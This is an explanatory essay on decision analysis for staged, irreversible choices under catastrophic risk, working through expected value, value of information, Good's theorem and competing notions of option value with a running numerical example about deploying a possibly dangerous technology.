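# Option value and information value in staged decisions under catastrophic risk

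## What makes a staged decision different from a single irreversible one?

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose well when results are uncertain, can be applied to choices that carry a small chance of irreversible disaster. A choice is irreversible if later choices cannot undo it, or can undo it only with great difficulty or expense. Flooding a valley behind a dam and releasing an engineered organism are examples, and deploying a powerful AI system may be another. In a staged decision, the decision maker instead splits the course of action into steps and keeps a real chance to stop or change course between them.

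Staging a decision delays its benefits, and benefits that arrive late are partly lost. Going ahead at once is therefore sometimes better, even when disaster is a possible outcome, and telling when this is so takes some arithmetic.

### Expected value

To find the expected value of an option, multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. Take a technology that is safe with probability 0.98 and dangerous with probability 0.02. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 5 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, deploying it causes a single loss, L. Nobody can take the technology back after deployment. The units are arbitrary, but they measure how good or bad an outcome is, so a loss of 200 is exactly twice as bad as a loss of 100. Deploying now is then worth

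0.98 × (5 + 5) − 0.02 × L = 9.8 − 0.02L.

The expected value of deploying is 7.8 if L is 100, 3.8 if L is 300, and −10.2 if L is 1,000. Never deploying is worth 0, so deploying is better at the two smaller losses and much worse at the largest. The two options are equal at L = 490. The chance of disaster is 2 percent throughout. A catastrophic tail risk is a small probability of a loss so large that it weighs heavily in the expected value. At L = 1,000, for example, the possible loss subtracts 20 from the expected value, while the benefits add only 9.8.

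*Decision Trees for Decision-Making* (Magee, 1964) explains expected value to business readers in a common way, as the average result if the same situation came up over and over. This picture suits a company with many investments better than a society with one chance. At L = 100, deployment happens once and either yields 10 or loses 100, never the expected 7.8. Some theorists would let a cautious person give the bad outcome more weight than its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes one such proposal, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which adds a function for attitudes to risk. The calculations here use plain expected value.

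### Drawing the tree and solving it backwards

A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. Magee draws a square for each choice and a circle for each chance event. The smallest tree for the technology starts with one square and two branches, "deploy" and "never". The "never" branch ends with a value of 0. The "deploy" branch leads to a circle, which splits into a safe branch (probability 0.98, value 10) and a dangerous one (probability 0.02, value −L).

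Someone who has deployed cannot go back, but someone who has not deployed today can still deploy tomorrow. This tree has only one square, so it cannot show the difference between "not now" and "never", which is a stronger commitment. Adding a second square further to the right shows that difference.

A decision tree with two successive decisions is solved by starting with the later one. In Magee's example, an invented company called Stygian Chemical must choose between a big plant for $3 million and a small one for $1.3 million, which it could enlarge after two years for another $2.2 million. If it builds the small plant and early demand is high, expanding is worth $2,672,000 after subtracting the cost of expansion. That is $160,000 more than leaving the plant alone, so the company would expand. Magee then treats the $2,672,000 as a payoff the company receives when it reaches the later decision,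 and uses it to compare the two plants. He calls this procedure rollback; it is also known as backward induction.

In Magee's example, building the big plant at once is worth $3.6 million, while building small with the option to expand is worth $2.4 million. Keeping the choice open costs the company more than it expects to gain from using it. Early demand has a 70 percent chance of being high, so the option to expand adds only 0.7 × $160,000, or $112,000, to the value of building small. If high demand lasts, which is the most likely outcome, even an enlarged small plant earns $300,000 a year less than a big one.

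A decision tree also includes only the branches that someone thought to draw. Magee advised managers to include only the events that mattered to them, which works for a chemical plant but less well when the worst outcome may be one that nobody has thought of. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) discusses truncated trees, in which a subjective valuation replaces everything past the point where the tree is cut off, and suggests that they may help justify the contentious precautionary principle.

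### Learning between one choice and the next

The staged decision adds a third branch to the first square, which is to wait one period. During that period researchers test the technology, and afterwards the decision maker reaches a second square and chooses again. Waiting permanently gives up the first period's benefit. We assume that the test costs nothing else and that it raises an alarm for 90 percent of dangerous technologies and 10 percent of safe ones.

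How worrying is an alarm? Bayes's rule gives the answer. The probability of danger after an alarm is the probability of danger and an alarm together, divided by the probability of an alarm from any cause:

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.018 ÷ 0.116 ≈ 0.155.

Even after an alarm, the technology is probably safe, because safe technologies are so much more common at the outset that most alarms are false. If there is no alarm, the probability of danger falls from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. Stygian Chemical's planners revise their estimate in the same way. Before opening, they put the chance of lasting high demand at 60 percent. After two years of high demand, they raise it to 60 ÷ 70, or about 86 percent.

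If L = 300, we can work backwards from the decision that follows the test. After an alarm, deploying for the one remaining period is worth about −42, so the decision maker should refuse, even though the odds are better than five to one that refusing is unnecessary. After a clean result, which has probability 0.884, deploying is worth about 4.31. Waiting for the test is therefore worth 0.884 × 4.31, or about 3.81, which is almost the same as the 3.80 from deploying at once.

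| Loss L | Deploy now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait for the fallible test | Wait for a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 300 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | −10.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

In the waiting columns, the decision maker takes the best choice still available at the second square, which may be never to deploy. The last column is always 0.98 × 5 = 4.9, regardless of the size of the possible loss, because a perfect test lets through only safe technologies. The part of a waiting strategy's value that comes from expecting to learn is called quasi-option value.

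### A plan is a rule, and someone has to follow it

"Deploy in the second period" is a single decision with a later date, not a staged decision, because it means deploying whatever the test finds. The test has two possible findings and each leaves two possible acts, so there are four complete plans. At L = 300, always deploying is worth −1.1, never deploying is worth 0, deploying only after a clean result is worth 3.81, and deploying only after an alarm is worth −4.91. Magee quotes Pierre Massé, then a senior French planning official, who made the general point that today's decision depends on tomorrow's, and tomorrow's will depend on what people have learned by then.

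The good plan is worth 3.81 only if the decision maker would really refuse after an alarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. A naïve Ulysses chooses that path because it is on the decision tree. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts that he won't want to leave once he hears the singing, so he rules out that path and has the crew tie him to the mast. Defenders of "resolute" choice hold that in some conditions an agent can simply stick to the original plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that anyone can count on acting against the preferences they will have at the time. That doubt seems right for organizations, where the people who drew up the plan may have left.

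The mistake causes a large loss in the running example. Suppose a company promises to stop after an alarm, but by then it has customers waiting and will deploy regardless. At L = 300, the true value of its staged plan is −1.1. Deploying at once would have been better, with a value of 3.8, because the staged plan runs the same risk for half the benefit.

### Discounting and the hazard rate

Real periods last years, and analysts usually give later benefits less weight. They divide a benefit that arrives in t years by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. The UK finance ministry's guidance, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), sets r at 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, so a benefit 30 years away counts for about 36 percent of the same benefit today. Discounting makes little difference when two periods are a year apart. It would reduce the 9.8 in the running example to about 9.6,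 and the calculations here leave it out. Over longer gaps it can reverse a choice. When Magee discounts Stygian Chemical's earnings at 10 percent a year, expanding the small plant is no longer worthwhile, although starting with the big plant is still better, by $290,000.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through t years is 0.99^t, which is 74 percent after 30 years and 37 percent after 100. When a benefit has value only if the world survives, its expected value is multiplied by this chance, so the hazard works almost exactly like an addition to the discount rate. HM Treasury's 3.5 percent discount rate includes a similar allowance of one percentage point for "catastrophic risk", along with 0.5 for impatience and 2 for the expectation that people will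 be richer.

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the ministry, object that this one percentage point combines existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. They would keep the number but justify it on the grounds that most projects bring the largest benefits in good times. They account separately for severe shocks that society survives, which lower the risk-free rate by half a percentage point. Such shocks lower the rate because they leave people alive but poor, which makes later benefits more valuable to them, whereas a disaster that ends everything raises it by making those benefits less likely to reach anyone.

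A hazard also differs from the danger in the running example, even when the total risk is about the same. A hazard of 1 percent in each of two periods gives a total risk of 1.99 percent, close to the example's 2 percent. But the technology in the example is either safe or dangerous from the start, and testing can reveal which. If chance instead determines the outcome separately in each period, testing the technology today may provide no information, and the way to avoid a period's risk is not to use the technology during that period.

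Neither device deals with irreversibility. A discount rate shrinks a future loss whether or not anyone could have changed course before it arrived. Freeman and Groom make this point and recommend real options methods for extinction and lock-in. Those methods value the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly step later.

### Delay, a limited first step, a hedge

There are three ways to avoid deciding everything at once, and people often argue for one with reasons that support another.

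Delay keeps the technology out of use while time or research produces findings. It helps only if those findings will arrive without wider use (learning by waiting) and could change the decision. Otherwise, as the "learn nothing" column shows, delay never beats the better of deploying now and never deploying. Philosophers have a result that free evidence is always worth seeking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to a 1967 paper by Good. That result does not justify delay, because evidence is not free when waiting for it means giving up a period's benefits.

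A limited first step puts the technology into use on a small scale, as Stygian Chemical's small plant would have done. It suits learning by doing, where people can discover the facts only by using the technology. But it depends on more conditions than delay does. The small version must show the same faults as the large one, the harm it can do must be small, and the decision maker must be able to stop. If a dangerous technology does its full damage at any scale, a trial risks as much harm as full deployment for a smaller payoff.

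A hedge is a measure paid for now that reduces the loss, or keeps a response available, if the bad case turns out to be true. Freeman and Groom give pandemic preparedness as an example of what they call social insurance, because it provides little benefit in most years and a great deal in the worst ones. They would discount such projects at 1.5 percent, compared with 3 percent for ordinary ones. A hedge that only reduces the loss can work without new information, but one that keeps a response available requires somebody to notice the bad case in time and have the power to respond. Even a strong hedge may not be enough by itself to justify deployment. Before subtracting its own cost, a hedge that halves the loss raises the value of immediate deployment from 3.8 to 6.8 at L = 300. At L = 1,000, it raises the value from −10.2 to −0.2, which is still worse than never deploying.

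In many of the remaining cases, the right choice depends on how much benefit is lost by waiting. Here, waiting loses one period's expected benefit, 4.9, so with the fallible test the decision maker should wait only if L is above about 299. If the first period yielded 1 instead of 5, waiting would be better once L was above about 82.

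## How much is information worth before an irreversible choice?

In the running example, waiting for a test means losing a whole period's benefit, which makes it hard to see what the result itself is worth. Suppose instead that the test gives its result immediately, before anyone decides whether to deploy. A safe technology that passes then yields its full benefit of 10. The test still raises an alarm for 90 percent of dangerous technologies and 10 percent of safe ones.

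The value of information is the rise in expected value from learning something before choosing instead of after. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer showed how to calculate it in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed the idea for decision analysts in "Information Value Theory" (1966).

### Perfect information

The calculation is simplest for an imaginary test that never makes a mistake. Write U(a, s) for the value of act a when the true state of the world is s, and p(s) for the probability of that state. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is then

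EVPI = Σₛ p(s) maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) U(a, s).

The first term is the average value of choosing the best act in each state. The second is the highest average value that a single act can achieve across all states, which is the best anyone can do without information.

At L = 1,000, a decision maker with perfect information deploys if the technology is safe and refuses if it is dangerous, for an expected value of 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. Without information, the best choice is not to deploy, which is worth 0, so perfect information is worth 9.8. At L = 300, the best choice without information is to deploy, which is worth 3.8, so perfect information adds only 9.8 − 3.8 = 6.

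Perfect information becomes more valuable as the loss from a disaster, L, grows, but only up to L = 490, where deploying and never deploying are equally good. Below that point, an uninformed decision maker deploys, so the information is worth the expected loss it prevents, 0.02 × L. Above it, an uninformed decision maker never deploys, so the information is worth the expected benefit of deploying when the technology is safe, which is 9.8 however large L is. This ceiling depends on "never deploy" being an available option with a value of 0.

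No real test can be worth more than perfect information, so EVPI is a quick way to reject expensive research. Here, a study that costs more than 9.8 is not worth commissioning, however good it is.

### A test that makes mistakes

Raiffa and Schlaifer called the value of an imperfect test the expected value of sample information (EVSI). If e stands for a possible test result, then

EVSI = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) U(a, s).

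The decision maker now chooses the best act for each test result, using the probabilities that Bayes's rule gives after that result.

A technology is safe and passes with probability 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882. It is dangerous and passes with probability 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Deploying only after a clean result is therefore worth

0.882 × 10 − 0.002 × L = 8.82 − 0.002L.

At L = 1,000 this comes to 6.82, which is also the value of the test, since the alternative is worth 0. The test is worth 2.98 less than perfect information, which is worth 9.8. False alarms lose 0.98 of this by keeping some safe technologies out of use, and missed dangers lose the other 2.

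| Loss L | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the fallible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | deploy (8.8) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 100 | deploy (7.8) | 2.0 | 0.82 |
| 300 | deploy (3.8) | 6.0 | 4.42 |
| 490 | either (0) | 9.8 | 7.84 |
| 1,000 | never deploy (0) | 9.8 | 6.82 |
| 3,000 | never deploy (0) | 9.8 | 2.82 |
| 10,000 | never deploy (0) | 9.8 | 0 |

The test is worth nothing at either end of the table because neither result would change the decision. If L is below about 54, even the 15.5 percent risk after an alarm is worth taking for a benefit of 10. If L is above 4,410, even the 0.23 percent risk after a clean result is too high.

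The value peaks at 7.84 when L is 490, where the decision maker is indifferent between the two acts. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows that this pattern is general. A source of information is worth most to someone who is indifferent beforehand, because that person needs only a little evidence to choose the better option. Its value falls as the initial preference for one option grows stronger.

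### Higher stakes demand a better test

In the example, a worse potential disaster makes the test more valuable only up to L = 490. Beyond that point, the test is useful because a clean result can justify going ahead, but the harm from each dangerous technology it wrongly passes grows with L. The test's value therefore falls steadily until L = 4,410, when a clean result no longer justifies going ahead.

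A larger loss, L, does require a more accurate test. If the false alarm rate stays at 10 percent, a clean result justifies deployment only when 8.82 is greater than 0.02 × (miss rate) × L, so the miss rate must be below 441 ÷ L. At L = 10,000, the test must catch about 95.6 percent of dangerous technologies. At L = 1,000,000, it must catch 99.96 percent. It is also hard to demonstrate such a low miss rate for a disaster nobody has seen.

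A test that catches 99 percent of dangerous technologies is worth 6.82 at L = 10,000, the same as the original test is worth at L = 1,000. So for someone facing a very large loss, spending money to improve a test can be worth much more than spending it to run the existing one.

### Results that nobody would act on

The formula for EVSI assumes that the decision maker picks the best act after each result. If a company will deploy whatever the test shows, like the one with customers waiting, the test has no value for its decision, though the company may still learn something from it. The same is true for an opponent of the technology whom no clean result could persuade.

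Other decision makers may give in to pressure only some of the time. Suppose that at L = 1,000 the decision maker has probability q of deploying after an alarm. Deploying after every alarm would change the plan's expected value by 0.98 − 18 = −17.02, so the plan is worth 6.82 − 17.02q. If q is above about 40 percent, the plan is worse than having no test and never deploying.

A rule that requires a company to run the test, but not to pass it, is worse still. If the rule allows a launch that the authorities would otherwise have blocked, the true effect of testing at L = 1,000 is −10.2, the value of deploying without a test.

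### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good showed that looking at free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone who acts on the results. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) traces this result to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson and to notes that Frank Ramsey never published. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) argues that Hosiasson was a neglected forerunner.

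The theorem is less obvious than it sounds, because true evidence can mislead. A false alarm, for example, leads the decision maker to refuse a safe technology worth 10. The proof shows that the expected loss from such cases, judged before the test, never exceeds the expected gain from the helpful ones. Let a\* be the act with the highest expected utility before the test, and let aₑ be the best act after result e.

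1. After any result e, the expected utility of aₑ is at least as high as that of a\*, because a\* is still available and aₑ is the best act there is.
2. Multiply both sides by the probability of e and add up over all the results. The left side becomes the expected utility of testing first.
3. The right side becomes the expected utility of a\* given each result, averaged over the results. That average is simply the expected utility of choosing a\* now.

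So testing first is at least as good as choosing now, and it is strictly better if some possible result would make another act better than a\*. At L = 300, for example, false alarms reduce the expected payoff by 0.098 × 10 = 0.98, while true alarms increase it by 0.018 × 300 = 5.4. The difference is the 4.42 in the table.

The proof assumes that the evidence is free, though Pettigrew notes that one can subtract any cost and compare again. It also assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't change the facts or the options, so it does not cover a laboratory that grows a dangerous organism in order to test it. The decision maker must maximize expected utility and update by Bayes's rule. The evidence must be true and must come from a fixed set of results that cannot overlap.

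Pettigrew shows why overlap between possible answers matters. A handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, with equal probability. If you ask its owner about the colour, he answers "rose or teal" when it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. You can accept a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Without asking, you should decline, since its expected value is −1/3. But if you take either answer at face value, you will think teal has an even chance and accept. Asking then guarantees that you accept a gamble with negative expected value, although every answer is true. Someone makes a similar mistake if they read a developer's published test results without allowing for the ones it would have withheld.

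Philosophers have tried to relax the other assumptions, with mixed success. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light. But according to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem fails for people whose probabilities are imprecise, at least under the plausible decision rules for such people. This exception matters for catastrophic risks because an expert may be willing to say only that the chance of disaster is between 0.5 and 5 percent. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's unqualified conclusion "clearly false". The theorem is safest as a statement about ideal conditions, and anyone who argues against testing should be able to name the condition that fails.

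### Which of two tests is better?

Good's theorem compares running a test with not running one. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one experiment is better than another for everybody, whatever their stakes and prior beliefs. Experiment A is better than experiment B in this sense exactly when one could produce B's results by randomly scrambling A's results, without knowing the truth.

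Reversing one in eight results of the fallible 90/10 test at random produces a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous technologies and raises an alarm for 20 percent of safe ones. Anyone with the 90/10 test could therefore make an 80/20 test, so no one who maximizes expected utility should prefer the 80/20 test to the 90/10 test.

Many pairs of tests have no such ranking. For example, a stricter test might catch 99 percent of dangerous technologies but also raise an alarm for 40 percent of safe ones. Random scrambling can't turn the original test into this one, or this one into the original. The original is worth more at L = 1,000 (6.82 versus 5.68), but the stricter test is worth more at L = 3,000 (5.28 versus 2.82). They are worth the same at about L = 1,633.

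People who agree about how two tests perform can still disagree about which is better if they disagree about how bad a disaster would be (L). "More accurate" therefore has no single meaning here, and a regulator who chooses one of the tests implicitly takes a view of L.

### Why a little information may be worth nothing

Most goods bring diminishing returns, but Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that information often brings increasing returns at first. Under certain conditions, the first small amount has a marginal value of zero, so at any fixed price per unit, a small enough amount is worth less than it costs.

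In the running example, a test that is equally accurate for safe and dangerous technologies can range from 50 percent accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss, to 100 percent. At L = 1,000, a clean result justifies deployment only if the accuracy is above about 67 percent, so a less accurate test is worth nothing. Above that threshold, each additional percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.3 to the test's value.

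If each point of accuracy above 50 percent has the same price, the decision maker should buy a perfect test when that price is below 0.196 and no test when it is above. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) lists such jumps in demand among the consequences of the theorem, along with a tendency for people to specialize in producing information.

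Radner and Stiglitz's own result also covers choices that can vary smoothly, such as how widely to deploy a technology. For these, a little evidence moves the best choice only a little. Expected value barely changes near the best choice, so such a small adjustment gains almost nothing.

Chade and Schlee also explain when the result fails. If two acts are equally good beforehand, a slight change in the probabilities can justify a large change in behaviour. So at L = 490, the first percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.196.

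The result can also fail when a test rarely gives an answer but is conclusive when it does. At L = 1,000, the decision maker would not deploy without a test. A method that proves safety for just 1 percent of safe technologies, and never for a dangerous one, is worth 0.098 because it permits a few deployments. A method that proves danger in 1 percent of dangerous cases is worth nothing, because the decision maker still would not deploy. It would have to catch more than 51 percent of dangerous technologies before failing to find danger would justify deployment. At L = 300, the decision maker would deploy by default, so proving danger in even 1 percent of dangerous cases is worth 0.06.

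Repeating a test can show the same pattern. At L = 10,000, a single run of the 90/10 test is worth nothing, but two independent runs are worth 5.94, because a dangerous technology passes both only 1 percent of the time. A third run raises the total to 6.94, so the return on each added run rises at first and then falls. This calculation depends on the runs being independent. If the second run always repeats the first run's errors, it adds nothing.

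Researchers still debate how generally this holds, partly because information has no natural unit. Chade and Schlee conclude that increasing returns are difficult to rule out in any fairly general model. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural way of measuring the amount of information gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does. The safer lesson for staged decisions is that a modest research programme may be too small to change any decision, even when a larger one would be well worth its cost.

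### Can it be rational to refuse free evidence?

Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximizes expected utility, and the most developed challenge to the theorem comes from people who reject that assumption. Buchak (2010) argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* that someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may be rational to decide without looking at more evidence, when the risk that the evidence is misleading outweighs the possible gain.

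Her theory starts from preferences that many people share. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) describes a lottery with 100 tickets. You can have $1,000 for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. Many people take the certain $1,000. If tickets 12 to 100 instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble, since neither option is safe any more. Expected utility theory rules out this switch, because the change affects both options equally.

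Suppose such a person could first learn whether their ticket is among the first 11. If it is, the two problems become identical, and they must choose the same way in both. In one of them, then, learning this would lead them to take the option they now think is worse, so they would rather not know.

Buchak's rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(x) = x, the answer is ordinary expected value. If r(x) = x², improvements count for less and the worst case for more. With r(x) = x² and L = 40, the scores in the running example are

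deploy without testing: −40 + 0.98² × 50 = 8.02

test, then decide: −40 + 0.998² × 40 + 0.882² × 10 = 7.62.

The risk-avoidant decision maker would give up as much as 0.4 to avoid seeing a free result. After an alarm, she would refuse to deploy, even though most alarms are false and someone who maximizes expected value would still deploy. Buchak's explanation, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout, is that a risk-avoidant person needs more confidence to take a risk and is therefore more easily deterred by bad information.

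This does not give risk-avoidant people a general reason to skip safety tests. With the same r, the decision maker refuses the test only if L is between about 25 and 51 or between about 1,950 and 2,200, and she wants the test at all losses between those two ranges. In the higher range, she would not deploy without the test but would deploy after a clean result. Before testing, she considers that plan too risky, so she refuses the test.

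Her refusal also depends on her being unable to commit to a choice in advance. If she could commit to deploying at L = 40 whatever the result, looking would do no harm. Campbell-Moore and Salow point out that resolute choosers avoid the problem this way, though somewhat trivially, since someone who has committed to ignoring a result gains nothing from seeing it.

Buchak had tried to soften her conclusion by suggesting that refusing evidence might be a sensible way to pursue one's goals and still be a fault in an inquirer, whose aim is accurate belief. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this defence fails, because if people may weigh risks to their money or safety in Buchak's way, they should be able to weigh risks to the accuracy of their beliefs in the same way. For example, suppose someone is 65 percent confident of a claim and could see evidence that would move her to either 70 or 60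 percent. If her risk function is r(x) = x², she does better by not looking, on every measure of accuracy that meets Campbell-Moore and Salow's conditions. The main condition is that a rational person should regard her own degree of confidence as the best available.

Campbell-Moore and Salow do not say whether to accept that a good inquirer may sometimes turn away from free and relevant evidence, or to take that conclusion as a reason to reject Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance. The second response seems more plausible for decisions made on behalf of the public. At L = 2,000, the person who refuses the test gives up 4.82 in expected value, almost half of what perfect information could provide, to protect herself from a choice she would endorse once she had seen the result.

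## What is the ability to decide later worth?

Information about a risky technology often takes months or years to arrive, and it is useful only if the choice is still open then. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". They use the phrase for three different quantities, and confusing them can lead to a mistaken argument for delay.

### Three meanings of option value

The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced the idea of option value in 1964 to explain why people might pay to preserve a park they may never visit. Later economists defined this kind of option value as the most a person would pay in advance to keep a service available, minus the average benefit they expect from it. The difference depends on the person's attitude to risk.

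Suppose a woman has $1,000, her utility rises with the logarithm of money, and she has an even chance of falling ill. A local hospital would save her from a loss of $400 if she did. Her expected benefit is $200, but she would pay up to about $225 to keep the hospital open because it protects her in bad years. The $25 difference is the hospital's option value. A park that has an even chance of giving her an extra $400 worth of enjoyment also has an expected benefit of $200, but she would pay only up to about $180 for it. Its option value is −$20 because it only makes good years better.

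In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher found a different reason for caution, as did Claude Henry in the same year. If people will learn more about the value of a wild valley, leaving it alone for now lets them use what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value, to distinguish it from Weisbrod's option value. They concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict an irreversible activity to some degree. Fisher points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion and is never negative.

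The idea of real option value comes from finance. A call option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price, and a firm that could build a factory has a similar right. The main sources for this approach are McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, published in a journal in 1986) and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

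Dixit and Pindyck describe a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $600 after subtracting the cost. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the opportunity is worth $773 today. The difference, $173, is Dixit and Pindyck's option value.

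### Waiting one period for the truth

In the running example, let L be 300, and suppose that by the end of the first period, research reveals whether the technology is safe. The only drawback of the research is the delay, and it can be done without deploying the technology.

Deploying now is still worth 3.8, waiting without learning anything 0, and waiting for the truth 4.9. Write X for the value of deploying in the second period, which is 5 with probability 0.98 and −300 with probability 0.02. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it:

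E[max(0, X)] − max(0, E[X]) = 4.9 − 0 = 4.9.

A planner who ignores the prospect of learning compares 3.8 with 0 and deploys. Taking learning into account raises the value she places on waiting from 0 to 4.9, so she waits. But waiting makes her only 1.1 better off, because she gives up a plan worth 3.8. An analyst who reports "an option value of 4.9" and lets readers take it as the gain from delay overstates that gain more than fourfold.

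| Loss L | Deploy now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait, learn the truth | Quasi-option value | Net gain from being able to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 200 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 245 | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 300 | 3.8 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 490 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | −10.2 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The last column compares the best plan available with the best the decision maker could do if she had to choose now or never. Below L = 245, deploying at once is still better than waiting. At L = 200, for instance, the quasi-option value is 4.0, but waiting would leave her 0.9 worse off.

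Waiting for the truth avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × L but gives up the first period's expected benefit of 4.9. The threshold is where these two amounts are equal, so the decision maker should wait only if the expected loss is larger.

The gain at L = 300 also depends heavily on how reliable the research is. If the research either settles the question or reveals nothing, waiting is better only if the chance of settling it is above about 78 percent. With the fallible test, the quasi-option value falls from 4.9 to 3.81, and the net gain from waiting falls from 1.1 to about 0.01.

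### A conditional value of information

Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) clarified how quasi-option value relates to the ordinary value of information. Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) describes quasi-option value as a conditional value of information, meaning how much learning is worth to someone who has already decided to keep the choice open, whether or not that was the best decision.

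The unconditional value is the value of the best plan with learning minus the value of the best plan without it. At L = 300, this is 4.9 − 3.8 = 1.1. Subtracting the 4.9 lost by waiting from the 6 that an instant answer is worth gives the same result. At L = 100, the unconditional value is 0, because the decision maker should deploy immediately and will never use the information. Fisher and Hanemann show that the conditional value is always at least as large as the unconditional one.

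Irreversibility matters because someone who can't undo an action can't use what they learn after taking it. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, follow Hanemann and express option value as the gain from information after waiting minus the gain from information after acting. When the action is fully irreversible, the second gain is zero.

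Suppose instead that withdrawing a dangerous technology after one period would undo half the damage. Learning the truth would then be worth 3 even to someone who had already deployed, which would raise the value of deploying now from 3.8 to 6.8. Waiting would still be worth 4.9, so deploying now would become the better choice.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the calculation with a wild relative of corn that grows in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it is perennial, and breeders might use it to create a cheaper crop, but only if its habitat survives. They assume a 25 percent chance that preserving the land will bring any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion, and a 90 percent chance that developing it will, with a maximum of $7 billion.

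Development has much higher expected future benefits than preservation, $3.111 billion compared with $0.763 billion. Even so, preservation has an option value of $0.328 billion, so development should begin now only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. Fisher and Hanemann admit that the example is partly hypothetical and that researchers had already found the plant.

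Their model assumes that learning does not depend on development. This is reasonable for the corn, since botanists learn about a wild plant by searching for it and testing it, not by clearing its habitat. It is less reasonable for a technology whose faults appear only in use. The model also treats development as all or nothing, and Hanemann notes that some of his conclusions need changing when people can choose any level in between.

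### Are quasi-option value and real option value the same?

Fisher argued that the environmental and financial concepts of option value were formally equivalent, which would let environmental economists use results from the much larger literature on investment. His proof subtracts the value of choosing now or never from the value of being able to wait. The first-period benefits cancel, which leaves the formula for quasi-option value.

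The terms cancel only if holding back in the first period is the best plan both with and without the prospect of learning. At L = 300, the best plan without learning is to deploy at once, so the terms do not cancel. Quasi-option value is 4.9, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 1.1.

Mensink and Requate (2003) pointed out the error in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. They split Dixit and Pindyck's value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is the gain or loss from delaying when nobody learns anything. In the running example, the pure postponement value is 0 − 3.8 = −3.8. Adding it to the quasi-option value of 4.9 gives Dixit and Pindyck's value, 4.9 − 3.8 = 1.1.

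Aslaksen and Synnestvedt replied that Fisher had overlooked the case in which a planner who expects to learn nothing would act at once, and that Mensink and Requate had overlooked the case in which she would wait. At L = 1,000, she would wait whether or not she expected to learn anything, and both measures equal 4.9.

The most complete account is by Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, who adds a third quantity. He calls it the simple option value, and it is what the chance to act later would be worth if nobody learned anything in the meantime. It is the "wait, learn nothing" column in the table. Write NPV, for net present value, for the advantage of acting now over never acting. The decision maker should act now if

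NPV > quasi-option value + simple option value.

At L = 200, 5.8 is more than 4.0 + 0.9, so she should deploy. For Dixit and Pindyck's factory, the quasi-option value is about $227 and the simple option value about $545. Their sum, $773, is more than $600, so the firm should wait. If the firm had left out the simple option value, it would have built too soon.

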